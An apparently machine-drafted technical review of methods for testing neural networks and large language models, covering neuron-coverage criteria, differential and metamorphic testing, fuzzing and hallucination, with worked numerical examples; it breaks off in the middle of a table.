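# Testing Large Language Models for Robustness and Hallucination

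## Language models, software quality, robustness and hallucination

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that continues text, and companies now embed LLMs in everyday software. An LLM answers a question by producing one small piece of text at a time. Quality analysis means finding, measuring and explaining how software fails to do what people want. For LLMs, much of this work concerns failures of robustness, such as changing an answer when someone only rewords the question, and hallucinations, which are false statements in fluent prose.

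Researchers developed most methods for testing neural networks by working with older designs, mainly networks that classify images or short sequences. How far those methods apply to language models depends on how a language model produces an answer.

### How a language model answers a prompt

Most current language models use the transformer, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The original English–German system had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position, because nothing else in the design represents word order. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes the vector at every position.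 The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. In Llama-7B, a fairly small model from Meta, the hidden states for a single token contain 131,072 numbers, 4,096 in each of 32 layers, according to *LUNA* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a proposal for analysing models through their hidden states.

Within a layer, self-attention mixes information between positions, and a small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. Self-attention works as follows. From each token's vector the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors too. To update one token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token in reach, and divides each result by the square root of the key's length $d_k$, which stops the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that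 sum to one. The token's new representation is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. For all tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Song and colleagues illustrate attention with the sentence "A baby sat on the chair". If the scaled scores for "sat" were 0 with "A", 2 with "baby" and 1 with itself (invented numbers), softmax would give weights of 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24, so "sat" would draw mostly on "baby". The layer computes the weights from each input, so "sat" would get different weights in another sentence. Song and colleagues also connect "sat" to "chair", which fits only a model that processes the whole sentence at once. Models built to generate text, such as the GPT and Llama families, mask later positions by setting their scores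 to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. In such a model, "chair" can draw on "sat", but "sat" cannot draw on "chair". A layer runs several of these computations in parallel, eight in the 2017 base model, and combines the results.

After the last layer the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" might get 0.92 and "a" 0.02, with the remainder spread thinly over everything else. A decoding rule then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable. Sampling draws at random according to the probabilities, so that "a" would turn up in about two runs out of a hundred. The chosen token joins the text, the model runs again on the longer text, and the cycle repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. This is autoregressive generation.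 The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps,

$$p(y_1,\dots,y_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the prompt together with every token produced before step $t$. An unlucky early token therefore stays in the text, and everything after it depends on it.

Two features of language models matter for testing. First, developers initially train them to give high probability to the next word in a very large body of text, and this objective does not include whether the text is true. Later rounds of training add other objectives. Second, the same prompt can produce different answers. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) reports that answers can vary even when sampling is turned off (greedy decoding), because of implementation and hardware details.

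Older neural network designs connect distant parts of an input less directly than self-attention does. A convolutional neural network (CNN), the usual choice for images in the earlier testing work, slides small grids of weights across its input. Each value depends on a small neighbourhood, so only a stack of layers connects distant parts. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads a sequence in order and computes each hidden state $h_t$ from the previous state $h_{t-1}$ and the current input. A word a hundred places back can affect the present state only through a hundred successive updates, whereas self-attention links the two positions in one step. The outputs differ at least as much, since most testing research on CNNs and RNNs dealt with classifiers, which return one label from a fixed list, while a language model returns a text.

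### What a test needs

A test runs a program on an input, and a test oracle judges the output. For an image classifier, the oracle can be a person's label, so the test fails if the person labels a picture "cat" and the network outputs "dog". Testers cannot try every input, so they also want a measure of when they have tried enough. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kroening et al., 2018) defines such a measure as a function $M(\mathcal{N},\mathcal{R},\mathcal{T})$ that takes a network, a set of test objectives and a set of tests, and returns a number between 0 and 1. If there are 50 objectives and the tests meet 40 of them, a simple version of $M$ gives 0.8. Such measures are called coverage criteria. One example is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. Testers hope that high coverage leaves fewer faults undiscovered,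 but the definition does not guarantee this, so it has to be checked empirically.

The oracle is the most obvious problem in testing language models. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, gives four reasons: outputs are open-ended, several responses to one input may be valid, small differences in context matter a great deal, and results vary between runs. Human labellers may also disagree about what counts as a correct answer. Agents are programs in which a language model plans steps and operates other software. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) makes the related point that an agent often has a range of acceptable outputs, which can change with the user. For example, a reply that suits a product manager may not suit a technical lead. An oracle for an agent therefore has to accept legitimate variation and still catch real failures.

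Metamorphic testing, which dates from 1998, offers a way to test a program when the right answer is unknown. It replaces the known answer with a metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs should relate when inputs are related. Terragni gives the example of squaring. A tester who doesn't know the square of a long number still knows that the number and its negative must have the same square, so the program has failed if it returns two different results. Formally, whenever an input relation $R_i$ holds, an output relation $R_o$ must also hold, $R_i \Rightarrow R_o$. A single such rule can serve for millions of automatically generated tests.

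White-box testing uses the model's internal values, such as its hidden states, so it requires public weights or the developer's cooperation. Black-box testing uses only prompts and outputs. Ma, Yang and colleagues (2025) observe in *Rethinking Testing for LLM Applications* that testers of applications built on language models usually have only black-box access.

Many of the tools in this field are detectors, which give each answer or input a score, with a higher score meaning that a fault is more likely. The standard measure of a detector is ROC AUC, the chance that it scores a random faulty case above a random sound one. Suppose that a detector gives two hallucinated answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and four sound answers 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. There are eight ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a sound one. The answer at 0.9 outscores all four sound ones, and the answer at 0.4 outscores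 three, so the ROC AUC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation 1.0. (The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of faults caught against the share of sound cases wrongly flagged, as the alarm threshold moves.)

A detector with a high ROC AUC is not necessarily useful, because ROC AUC does not account for how rare faults are. If 10 of 1,000 answers are faulty, and the detector's threshold is set so that it flags nine of them along with a tenth of the sound answers, it raises 99 false alarms and 9 true ones.

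### The concerns that taxonomies name

Robustness and hallucination are only two aspects of a language model's trustworthiness. Several groups have tried to list them all, and their lists overlap but differ. *Trustworthy LLMs* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) divides trustworthiness into seven categories and 29 sub-categories, which are summarized in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Trustworthy LLMs* (2026). *DecodingTrust* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives. The benchmark report *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) uses six. *From Interpretability to Control* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) merges earlier lists into six dimensions to sort the 144 proceedings papers of TrustNLP, a yearly workshop on trustworthy language processing.

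| Taxonomy | Categories | Place of robustness | Place of hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Reliability, safety, fairness, resistance to misuse, explainability and reasoning, social norms, robustness | Its own category | Under reliability |
| Wang and colleagues | Toxicity, stereotype bias, adversarial robustness, out-of-distribution robustness, robustness to adversarial demonstrations, privacy, machine ethics, fairness | Three of the eight | No category |
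| *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy, machine ethics | Its own category | Nearest category: truthfulness |
| Gupta and colleagues | Fairness and bias, robustness and adversarial attack, privacy, machine ethics and safety, truthfulness, explainability | Its own category | Under truthfulness |

All four give robustness a clear place, but they differ in where they put hallucination. Liu and colleagues group it with inconsistency, miscalibration (confidence that does not match accuracy) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Wang and colleagues gave it no heading of its own but tested for it as part of robustness. They counted how often a model under attack gave a nonexistent answer, and they asked about events later than the training data to see whether the model would answer that it did not know.

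Interest in the topic has grown quickly since. Gupta and colleagues found no workshop papers on truthfulness in 2021 and 2022, but 14 in 2025 and 13 in 2026, more than they found on robustness in either year. The truthfulness label is somewhat imprecise, though. When one of the researchers and two language models sorted the papers independently, their agreement on truthfulness, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.65 and 0.67, compared with 0.88 on privacy. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means full agreement.

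### Why robustness and hallucination need different tests

Robustness has an exact definition for classifiers. In the terms of Huang and colleagues, a network is locally robust around an input $x_0$ if every input within some small distance $d$ of it gets the same label:

$$\lVert x-x_0\rVert_p\le d\;\Rightarrow\;\mathrm{label}(x)=\mathrm{label}(x_0)$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert_p$ is a standard measure of distance between lists of numbers, such as the pixel values of two images. An adversarial input, in the ordinary sense, is one that somebody has deliberately altered, usually slightly, to make the model err. In examples from Huang and colleagues, changing one pixel switches a network's classification of a traffic light from green to red, and misspelling two words switches a classifier's label for a medical record from "positive" to "negative".

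Sentences have no equally natural measure of distance. Replacing one word can preserve a sentence's meaning or reverse it, so the tester has to decide which changes should be harmless. Because the output is also text, the tester also has to decide when two answers count as the same. Robustness for language models is therefore defined more loosely, as keeping a correct answer when the input changes in a way that should not change the answer.

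Suppose a model answers 1912 when asked what year the Titanic sank, and 1915 when asked what year it went down. A tester can tell that at least one answer is wrong without knowing anything about the ship. This check relies on a metamorphic relation, which makes robustness comparatively easy to test. However, a model that answers 1915 both times passes, so a full test of robustness in the sense just defined would still have to establish that the first answer was correct.

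The consistent answer of 1915 is a hallucination, and the tester needs the correct date to catch it. Hallucination is fluent output that is false or that the given source does not support. Definitions vary, and some of the differences affect what a test can measure. Song and colleagues describe a common division into intrinsic hallucination, which contradicts the source, and extrinsic hallucination, which cannot be verified from it. Suppose a model summarises a note that reads "The clinic opened in 1998 and has 40 beds." Giving the opening year as 1989 would be an intrinsic hallucination. Adding that the clinic specialises in heart surgery would be an extrinsic one, even if it happens to be true.

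The division between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination is harder to apply than it looks. Song and colleagues' example of intrinsic hallucination does not really fit their definition. In it, a model answers yes when a user asks whether it has human qualities, which contradicts reality rather than any text the user supplied. Their extrinsic example fits better. A user asks where the NASDAQ share index will go tomorrow, and the model replies that it will rise. To check output against a document, a tester needs a reliable judgement of whether one text supports another. Checking it against the world instead requires a reliable record of the facts, and for many questions nobody has compiled one.

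### Adapting the older methods or replacing them

Ma and colleagues divide an application built on a language model into three layers and recommend a different approach to testing each. The outer shell of ordinary code (interfaces, input parsing, retries after an error) can keep its traditional tests. The layer that assembles prompts needs adapted versions of them. For instance, a tester might give a code-writing model 100 differently worded descriptions of the same function and require that at least 95% of the resulting programs work, rather than require identical output after every update. For the model itself, they expect a paradigm shift towards probabilistic evaluation. They still write that "completely discarding traditional methods is neither realistic nor necessary".

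Few people dispute the claim about the shell, but researchers disagree about whether older test methods can be adapted to the model itself or must be replaced. Song and colleagues argue that self-attention, size and autoregressive generation set language models apart from the CNNs and RNNs on which researchers developed the earlier techniques, but they still try to adapt one of those techniques. Terragni uses a method from 1998 that never required looking inside a program.

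## How software built on CNNs and RNNs was tested

Testers of ordinary programs often measure code coverage, the share of a program's statements or branches that a set of tests executes. Tests cannot reveal a fault in a line they never run. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a program that misbehaves only when its input is the hexadecimal number deadbeef, which random testing would almost never generate.

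Code coverage reveals very little about a neural network, though. *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains that a network is basically a series of matrix multiplications, and the branches in its code depend mostly on the sizes of the matrices, so very different inputs run the same lines. Pei and colleagues found that ten randomly chosen inputs were enough to execute every line of the Python code in all 15 networks they tested. Because the interesting behaviour comes from the learned weights, they proposed counting activated neurons instead of executed lines.

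### Neuron coverage

A neuron adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a learned weight, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. In the analogy of Pei and colleagues, a neuron corresponds to a program statement, since both transform what earlier ones produced. A neuron that outputs 0 has no effect on later neurons, much like a statement that never runs. A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold $t$. The neuron coverage of a test set $T$, for a network with neurons $N$, is then

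$$\mathrm{NCov}(T)=\frac{|\{n\in N:\ \mathrm{out}(n,x)>t\ \text{for at least one } x\in T\}|}{|N|}$$

(The formula printed in their paper has "for all" inputs, but their experiments count a neuron as soon as one input activates it.)

An example network has four neurons in two layers. It reads two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 and 1. The test set has two inputs, A and B.

| Neuron | Output | A = (0.9, 0.1) | B = (0.2, 0.8) |
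|---|---|---|---|
| $n_1$ (layer 1) | $\max(0,\ x_1-x_2)$ | 0.8 | 0 |
| $n_2$ (layer 1) | $\max(0,\ x_2-x_1)$ | 0 | 0.6 |
| $n_3$ (layer 2) | $\max(0,\ 0.5n_1+0.5n_2)$ | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| $n_4$ (layer 2) | $\max(0,\ n_1+n_2-0.9)$ | 0 | 0 |

With a threshold of 0, test A activates $n_1$ and $n_3$, so its coverage is 2/4. Adding test B activates $n_2$ and raises coverage to 3/4. A third test, (1, 0), would raise $n_4$ to 0.1 and bring coverage to 4/4. If the threshold were 0.5, A and B together would cover only $n_1$ and $n_2$, and at 0.75 they would cover only $n_1$.

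The threshold matters as much in real networks. Much of this research used MNIST, a set of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, and LeNet, a family of small CNNs that classify them. In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) ran the full MNIST test set through LeNet-1 and obtained 100% neuron coverage at a threshold of 0, but 23.81% at 0.75. Pei and colleagues also used 0.75 and the same test set, and they report 57.7% for LeNet-1, 76.4% for LeNet-4 and 83.6% for LeNet-5. For LeNet-1, 23.81% corresponds to 10 of 42 neurons and 57.7% to 30 of 52, so the two groups evidently counted different sets of neurons. Their copies of the network also differed, with accuracies of 90.6% and 98.3%. Coverage percentages are hard to compare across papers, even when the architecture, test set and threshold all match.

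Neuron coverage also does not measure which neurons activate together. Pei and colleagues motivate the metric with an imaginary classifier of cars and faces that mistakes a red-nosed clown for a car, because ordinary tests rarely activate its "red" and "nose" neurons together. But a red car and an ordinary face would cover both neurons separately, so adding the clown to the test set would not raise the score.

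### Searching for disagreements

A coverage score doesn't show whether any output is wrong. DeepXplore gets its test oracle from differential testing, an older technique of running several programs built for the same job and looking for disagreements. If one network labels a picture "car" and another labels it "face", at least one of them is wrong, so testers can detect the error without labeling the picture themselves.

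The search starts from a seed image that all the networks put in the same class $c$. DeepXplore picks one network $j$ at random and tries to make it change its answer while the others keep theirs. At the same time it tries to activate some neuron $n$ that no test has activated yet. Both aims go into one quantity, which it increases by changing the image $x$:

$$\sum_{k\neq j}F_k(x)[c]\;-\;\lambda_1 F_j(x)[c]\;+\;\lambda_2 f_n(x)$$

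Here $F_k(x)[c]$ is the probability that network $k$ gives to class $c$, $f_n(x)$ is the output of neuron $n$, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between the terms. DeepXplore uses gradients, as training does, but adjusts the image's pixels instead of the networks' weights. It changes the pixels in small steps until the networks disagree, then moves on to another seed, and stops once the tests reach a target coverage.

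Without constraints, such a search could produce images that no camera would take. Pei and colleagues therefore allowed only certain changes, such as lightening or darkening the whole image, or adding small black patches that imitate dirt on a lens. In one example, a network for self-driving cars correctly turns left on a road image but turns right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy.

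DeepXplore tested three networks on each of five tasks, which ranged from digit recognition to detecting malicious Android apps. From 2,000 seed inputs, it found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network, on average about one a second on a laptop. Its tests covered 34.4% more neurons than the same number of random test inputs, and 33.2% more than adversarial inputs.

In three trials on MNIST, switching on the coverage term raised neuron coverage by only 1.1 to 1.3 percentage points and reduced the number of disagreements between the networks, for example from 871 to 776. The images were further from their seeds in total pixel difference (283 against 238 in the same trial), which Pei and colleagues interpret as greater diversity. Pixel distance is a rough proxy for diversity, since two very different images can expose the same underlying fault. Differential testing also cannot detect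 a mistake that all the networks share, because it produces no disagreement.

### Finer criteria

Neuron coverage counts a neuron as covered whether its output is just above the threshold or far above it. *DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) proposes criteria that distinguish normal from unusual activity. It first profiles the network by running the training data through it and recording each neuron's lowest and highest outputs, $\mathrm{low}_n$ and $\mathrm{high}_n$. Outputs inside this range are in the major function region, and outputs outside it are in the corner-case region.

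For k-multisection coverage, the tester divides each neuron's range into $k$ equal sections $S^n_1,\dots,S^n_k$ and counts the sections that the tests reach:

$$\mathrm{KMNCov}(T,k)=\frac{\sum_{n\in N}|\{S^n_i:\ \mathrm{out}(n,x)\in S^n_i\ \text{for some } x\in T\}|}{k\,|N|}$$

The table below applies this and the other DeepGauge criteria to the four-neuron network, assuming that the neurons' outputs on the training data had a minimum of 0 and maximums of 0.7, 1, 0.5 and 0.1 respectively.

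| Criterion | What it counts | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage | Sections of the neurons' ranges that some test reaches | 6 of 16, with $k=4$ |
| Boundary coverage | Regions above or below a neuron's range that some test reaches, two per neuron | 1 of 8 |
| Strong activation coverage | Regions above a neuron's range only | 1 of 4 |
| Top-k neuron coverage | Neurons that are among the $k$ most active in their layer for some test | 3 of 4, with $k=1$ |
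| Top-k patterns | Distinct combinations of the most active neurons across all layers | 2, with $k=1$ |

The single corner case is $n_1$, which test A pushes to 0.8 although the training data never took it above 0.7.

In the DeepGauge experiments, Ma and colleagues measured coverage for ordinary test images, then added an equal number of adversarial ones and measured it again. On LeNet-4, one attack method raised k-multisection coverage from 39.7% to 52.3% (with $k=10{,}000$), boundary coverage from 9.1% to 16.2% and strong activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%. They conclude that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects. But the enlarged set had 20,000 images instead of 10,000, and adding tests can never lower any of these scores, so some of the increase could come from having more tests. On two larger image classifiers, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 distinct top-1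 patterns each, so this criterion measured little beyond the number of photographs.

Odena and Goodfellow object that neuron coverage and boundary coverage treat each neuron independently, so a few examples can exhaust both metrics. They cite a finding that 25 random MNIST images bring a classifier close to 100% neuron coverage.

A later criterion, NLC (short for neural coverage), looks at how neurons vary together. For every pair of neurons in a layer, the tester computes the covariance of their outputs across the tests. This is large when the two outputs move together, or in opposite directions, by large amounts. The covariance of a neuron with itself is its variance. For a layer $l$ with $m_l$ neurons whose outputs are $a_1,\dots,a_{m_l}$, NLC averages the absolute covariances and then adds up the layers:

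$$\mathrm{NLC}(T)=\sum_l\frac{1}{m_l^2}\sum_{i,j}\left|\mathrm{cov}(a_i,a_j)\right|$$

In the four-neuron example, the first layer has variances of 0.16 and 0.09 and a covariance of −0.12, which contributes (0.16 + 0.09 + 0.12 + 0.12)/4, or about 0.12. The second layer adds almost nothing because its outputs barely change between A and B. Two copies of A would score 0. Unlike the criteria that report a share, NLC has no upper limit, so a tester can use it to compare test sets but not to say that testing is 80% complete.

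Surprise adequacy, which Kim, Feldt and Yoo proposed in 2019, measures how much a single input differs from the training data. The tester records the outputs of a chosen group of neurons as a vector, called the input's activation trace, and compares it with the traces of the training data. One version estimates the density of training traces around the new trace and takes the negative logarithm of that density, so a trace in a sparse region gets a high score. Another version, for classifiers, defines surprise as $a/b$, where $a$ is the distance from the new trace to the nearest training trace of the predicted class, and $b$ is the distance from that training trace to the nearest training trace of any other class. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 4, the surprise is 0.5. If $a$ were 6, it would be 1.5, which suggests that the input is unfamiliar and its predicted class should be checked. To turn surprise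 into a coverage criterion, the tester divides a range of surprise values into sections and counts how many of them the tests reach, so a good test set includes both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

### Fuzzing as a loop

Coverage can also guide test generation. Fuzzing means running a program on randomly altered inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzers keep the inputs that make the program do something new, and they have found many serious bugs in ordinary software. Odena and Goodfellow's TensorFuzz applies this idea to neural networks.

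TensorFuzz starts with a small set of valid inputs, called the corpus. It picks one, favoring recent additions, and alters it at random, for instance by adding noise to an image or by deleting, inserting or replacing a character in a text. It then runs the network on the altered input. If a function written by the tester identifies the result as a fault, TensorFuzz adds the input to a list of failures. It also compares the network's activations with those from earlier inputs. If the nearest earlier activation vector is more than a set distance $L$ away, the input counts as new coverage and joins the corpus, where later rounds can alter it again.

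Suppose $L$ is 1 and the corpus has produced the activation vectors (0, 0) and (3, 0). An altered input with activations (0.5, 0.5) is about 0.7 from the first vector, so TensorFuzz discards it. An input with activations (1.5, 2) is 2.5 from both vectors, so TensorFuzz keeps it. Without the distance rule, almost every input would count as new, because activations rarely repeat exactly. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results by tracking only the last layer or the one before it.

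The first experiment in TensorFuzz used an MNIST classifier trained with a deliberately badly written loss function, so that some inputs might cause a numerical error (a "not a number" value). The classifier reached 98% accuracy in validation, and no image in MNIST triggered the error. In repeated trials, TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that did. The oracle was unusually easy here because a program can recognise a numerical error without knowing which digit the image shows.

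### State abstraction for RNNs

The neuron-based criteria are a poor fit for RNNs. A tester can unroll an RNN, treating each time step as a layer, and then apply the criteria as usual. But the number of layers then depends on the length of the input, and *DeepCruiser* (Du, Xie and colleagues, 2018) points out that this makes coverage hard to calculate.

An RNN updates a fixed-size hidden state at every step, and earlier inputs can affect later outputs only through that state. If two recordings bring a speech recogniser to the same state, it will respond identically to the same audio from then on. A map of the states and the moves between them is therefore a natural way to describe an RNN's behaviour, although the full map would be far too large to use.

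Du, Xie and colleagues, in *DeepStellar* (2019), the successor to DeepCruiser, build a reduced map, or abstract model, as follows.

1. They run the training data through the network and record the hidden state at every step. The sequence of states for one input is a trace.
2. They compress the states with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the states differ most, and keep only the first $k$ directions. One of their speech recognisers has states of 4,096 numbers, which they reduce to between two and six.
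3. They divide each direction into $m$ equal intervals. This makes a grid of $m^k$ cells, and all states in the same cell become one abstract state.
4. They count how often the traces move from each cell to each other cell, or stay where they are.
5. They divide each count by the total number of moves out of the starting cell, which gives a probability.

The result is a Markov chain, a finite set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them. Suppose three traces pass through the cells A‑B‑C, A‑B‑B‑C and A‑B‑A‑B. All four moves from A lead to B, so that transition has probability 1. Of the four moves from B, two lead to C, one stays in B and one returns to A, so these transitions have probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25.

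The chain is only an approximation, because two states in the same cell may differ in ways that affect later steps, and the compression discards information. The DeepCruiser version made the probabilities depend on the current input, but DeepStellar drops this dependence.

Basic state coverage is the share of the cells visited in training that the tests also visit, and basic transition coverage is the same share for moves. The chain can also be used to measure the similarity of two inputs, as the number of cells both visit divided by the number that at least one visits. The similarity was 0.71 for recordings of "This book is about science" and "This book is about literature".

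Du and colleagues used the similarity measure to detect adversarial inputs. To check a recording, they convert the network's transcript back to speech and compare the network's traces for the original and synthesised audio. The traces should be similar if the transcript is right, and differ if someone has altered the recording to make the network transcribe a command nobody spoke. The best ROC AUC was 0.89 for a speech recogniser and 0.97 for an RNN that classifies digits.

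These results depended heavily on the grid. The speech recogniser's ROC AUC of 0.89 came from three directions with ten intervals each. With 80 intervals each, it dropped to 0.50, no better than guessing, yet the digit classifier got its 0.97 with that same finer grid. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs carefully selected settings. *DeepSeer* (2023) adds that new states can fall outside the grid and that the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of directions. Six directions with 40 intervals each make about 4.1 billion cells. DeepSeer instead uses a statistical model to cluster similar states. Du and colleagues had considered some clustering methods, but judged that they would scale badly to large sets of states, and preferred the grid because it takes little computation.

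They also used the chain to guide a fuzzer for six hours on a GRU, a common type of RNN, trained on MNIST. Guided by state coverage, the fuzzer found 69,777 adversarial inputs, compared with 19,738 for unguided testing and 244 for DeepTest, an older tool that relies on neuron coverage and unrolling. Guided by transition coverage, it covered 94% of the transitions, compared with 43% under state coverage, but found only 35,228 adversarial inputs. Researchers later disputed whether coverage is a good guide to faults at all.

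### What the methods take for granted

These methods all assume that each input has one correct label, that a unit's output has a comparable meaning across inputs, and that the network is small enough to profile.

Two networks that give the same input different labels can't both be right if the input has only one correct label, so their disagreement reveals a fault. The rule that a slightly darker image should get the same answer as the original also relies on this assumption. Speech recognisers are a partial exception because they output a transcript, which can be partly wrong. Du and colleagues score it by word error rate, which measures how many word changes would turn it into the correct transcript. Each recording still has only one correct transcript. Odena and Goodfellow moved further from the assumption when they tried TensorFuzz on small language models that write one character at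 a time, but the tester has to specify in advance what counts as undesirable behaviour in these models.

The criteria pool a neuron's outputs over many inputs, so those outputs must have comparable meanings across inputs. A recorded range of 0 to 0.7 is useful only if an output of 0.6 indicates roughly the same thing in one image as in another. Pei and colleagues offer some evidence for this, though they concede that one can't always match a neuron to a recognisable feature. In LeNet-5, two images of the same digit shared on average 74 of about 84 active neurons, while images of different digits shared 46. The assumption does not hold in an unrolled RNN, because a given layer may play different roles for different inputs. State abstraction avoids that problem by comparing hidden states, which have the same format at every step.

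Profiling was already a burden for some of these networks. DeepGauge had to record ranges for as few as 52 neurons in LeNet-1 and as many as 94,059 in ResNet-50, an image classifier. For DeepCruiser, Du and colleagues profiled a speech recogniser whose state has 2,048 numbers. They could run only a fifth of the training data, which produced about 90 billion numbers, or some 720 gigabytes at eight bytes each. The tester also needs access to the training data, since both the neuron ranges and the grid cells come from it.

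## The case that attention, scale and text generation defeat those methods

Two later papers repeat parts of Song and colleagues' 2023 argument, which was based on self-attention, size and text generation. In *LeCov*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2024) argue that existing neuron criteria are inadequate because a language model's output unfolds over time. In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) name size and self-attention as the two characteristics that make these models harder to understand than older networks. The three papers are not independent, since Jiayang Song and Lei Ma are authors of all of them. Ma also led the work on DeepGauge, so the doubts come partly from people who built the older methods.

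Song and colleagues wrote cautiously that the three features make analysis "more challenging" and that the value of abstract models for language models was "still unknown". The stronger claim that the older methods fail requires showing, for each feature, that a language model lacks something the methods need.

### A memory that grows with the text

An RNN's state stays the same size, whether the network has processed ten seconds of audio or an hour. A transformer's memory grows with the text, because self-attention uses the keys and values of all earlier tokens. In a model that generates text, these do not change, so the software stores them. Llama-2-7B, a model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each stores a key and a value of 4,096 numbers for every token:

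$$2\times 32\times 4{,}096=262{,}144$$

After 1,000 tokens the model is drawing on about 262 million stored numbers, and at its limit of 4,096 tokens on about 1.07 billion.

This growth is a problem for Markov chains, which predict the next state from the present state alone. Suppose a tester builds a chain from the hidden states of the latest token, and two prompts each contain two earlier tokens. These earlier tokens have the same keys in both prompts but different values. For simplicity, each value is a single number, and every later token attends only to the first two.

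| | Prompt A (values 0 and 2) | Prompt B (values 1 and 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Latest token, weights 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Next token, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 |

The latest token has the same state in both prompts, but the next states differ because attention weights the stored values differently for the next token. A chain built on the latest state therefore cannot distinguish the two cases. This cannot happen in an RNN, where only the latest state carries over from earlier inputs.

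States with thousands of numbers are rarely identical, but in an abstract model they only have to be close enough to share a grid cell. In an RNN, a finer grid reduces the error this causes, because two nearly equal states given the same input lead to nearly equal next states. In a transformer, a finer grid might not reduce the error, because two nearly equal latest states can have very different stored keys and values.

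The Markov chain may still be useful. The latest hidden state combines information from earlier tokens, and in the last layer it determines the probabilities for the next token. It could therefore be enough to reveal a fault, even though it does not determine the rest of the text. Song and colleagues also tried chains over windows of two or three successive states, which recover a little of the history. They left to experiment, among other questions, how well a Markov chain describes text generation.

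### What counts as a neuron

Measuring neuron coverage requires a list of neurons, and a transformer layer has several candidates: the queries, keys and values, the attention weights, the output of each attention head (one of the parallel attention computations in a layer), the combined output of all heads, and the middle and final outputs of the feed-forward network. Ren and colleagues count four of these: the heads' outputs joined together, the combined output, and both feed-forward outputs. They leave out queries, keys and values because these are used to compute attention and they do not consider them independent units, but they propose including them in future work. Song and colleagues use only the output of each whole layer.

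The choice changes the size of the list. In Llama-2-7B, the middle of the feed-forward network has 11,008 units, while the other quantities have 4,096 each.

| Units counted | Per layer | Whole model |
|---|---|---|
| Layer outputs only, as in Song and colleagues | 4,096 | 131,072 |
| The four outputs that Ren and colleagues count | 23,296 | 745,472 |
| The same four plus queries, keys and values | 35,584 | 1,138,688 |

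A score of 60% would therefore mean three different things. Neither list includes the attention weights, even though they distinguish self-attention from a layer with fixed connections.

Testers also have to decide how to combine a unit's outputs across tokens, since every unit in a transformer has a separate output for each token. Ren and colleagues average them, much as testers of CNNs pool a unit's outputs over the positions in an image. The average is stable and takes little computation, but it can hide what happens at a single token. A neuron that outputs 5 on one token and 0 on nine others averages 0.5 and misses a threshold of 0.75, while a neuron that outputs 0.8 on every token passes. If the 5 occurred at the one wrong date in an otherwise correct sentence, averaging would have removed the signal the tester wanted.

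Xie and colleagues keep the time steps separate. They argue that ordinary neuron coverage ignores the "temporal semantics" of a language model, meaning that one prompt leads to a sequence of outputs. Their replacement counts a neuron $n$ as covered if its output $\phi_n^t(x)$ exceeds a threshold $h$ at any step $t$ for any prompt $x$ in the test set $\mathcal{X}$:

$$\mathrm{IHNC}(\mathcal{X},h)=\frac{|\{n:\ \phi_n^t(x)>h\ \text{for some } x\in\mathcal{X}\text{ and some } t\}|}{|N|}$$

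This formula adds "at some step" to the one for neuron coverage, so it would count the spiking neuron. But a long answer gives every neuron more chances to cross the threshold, so the score quickly approaches its maximum. In Llama-2-7B, 1,000 prompts generated from a single category of questions covered 91% of neurons. A stricter criterion from the same paper requires a neuron to cross the threshold more than $r$ times, but long answers make that easier too.

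Attention heads output vectors, so Xie and colleagues first reduce each vector to a summary such as its mean or variance, then divide the range of that summary into sections, as in k-multisection coverage. Two different vectors can have the same mean, so the summary also loses information. Testers can apply the criteria to a transformer after such changes, but they have to make choices that the original definitions did not require.

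### Size and the cost of counting

Whether 131,072 layer outputs per token are too many to cover depends on how the tester uses them. Ren and colleagues worked out how each coverage criterion's memory use and computing time grow with the number of neurons. The table applies their memory formulas to layers of 100 and 4,096 neurons.

| Criterion | Items to track | 100 neurons | 4,096 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
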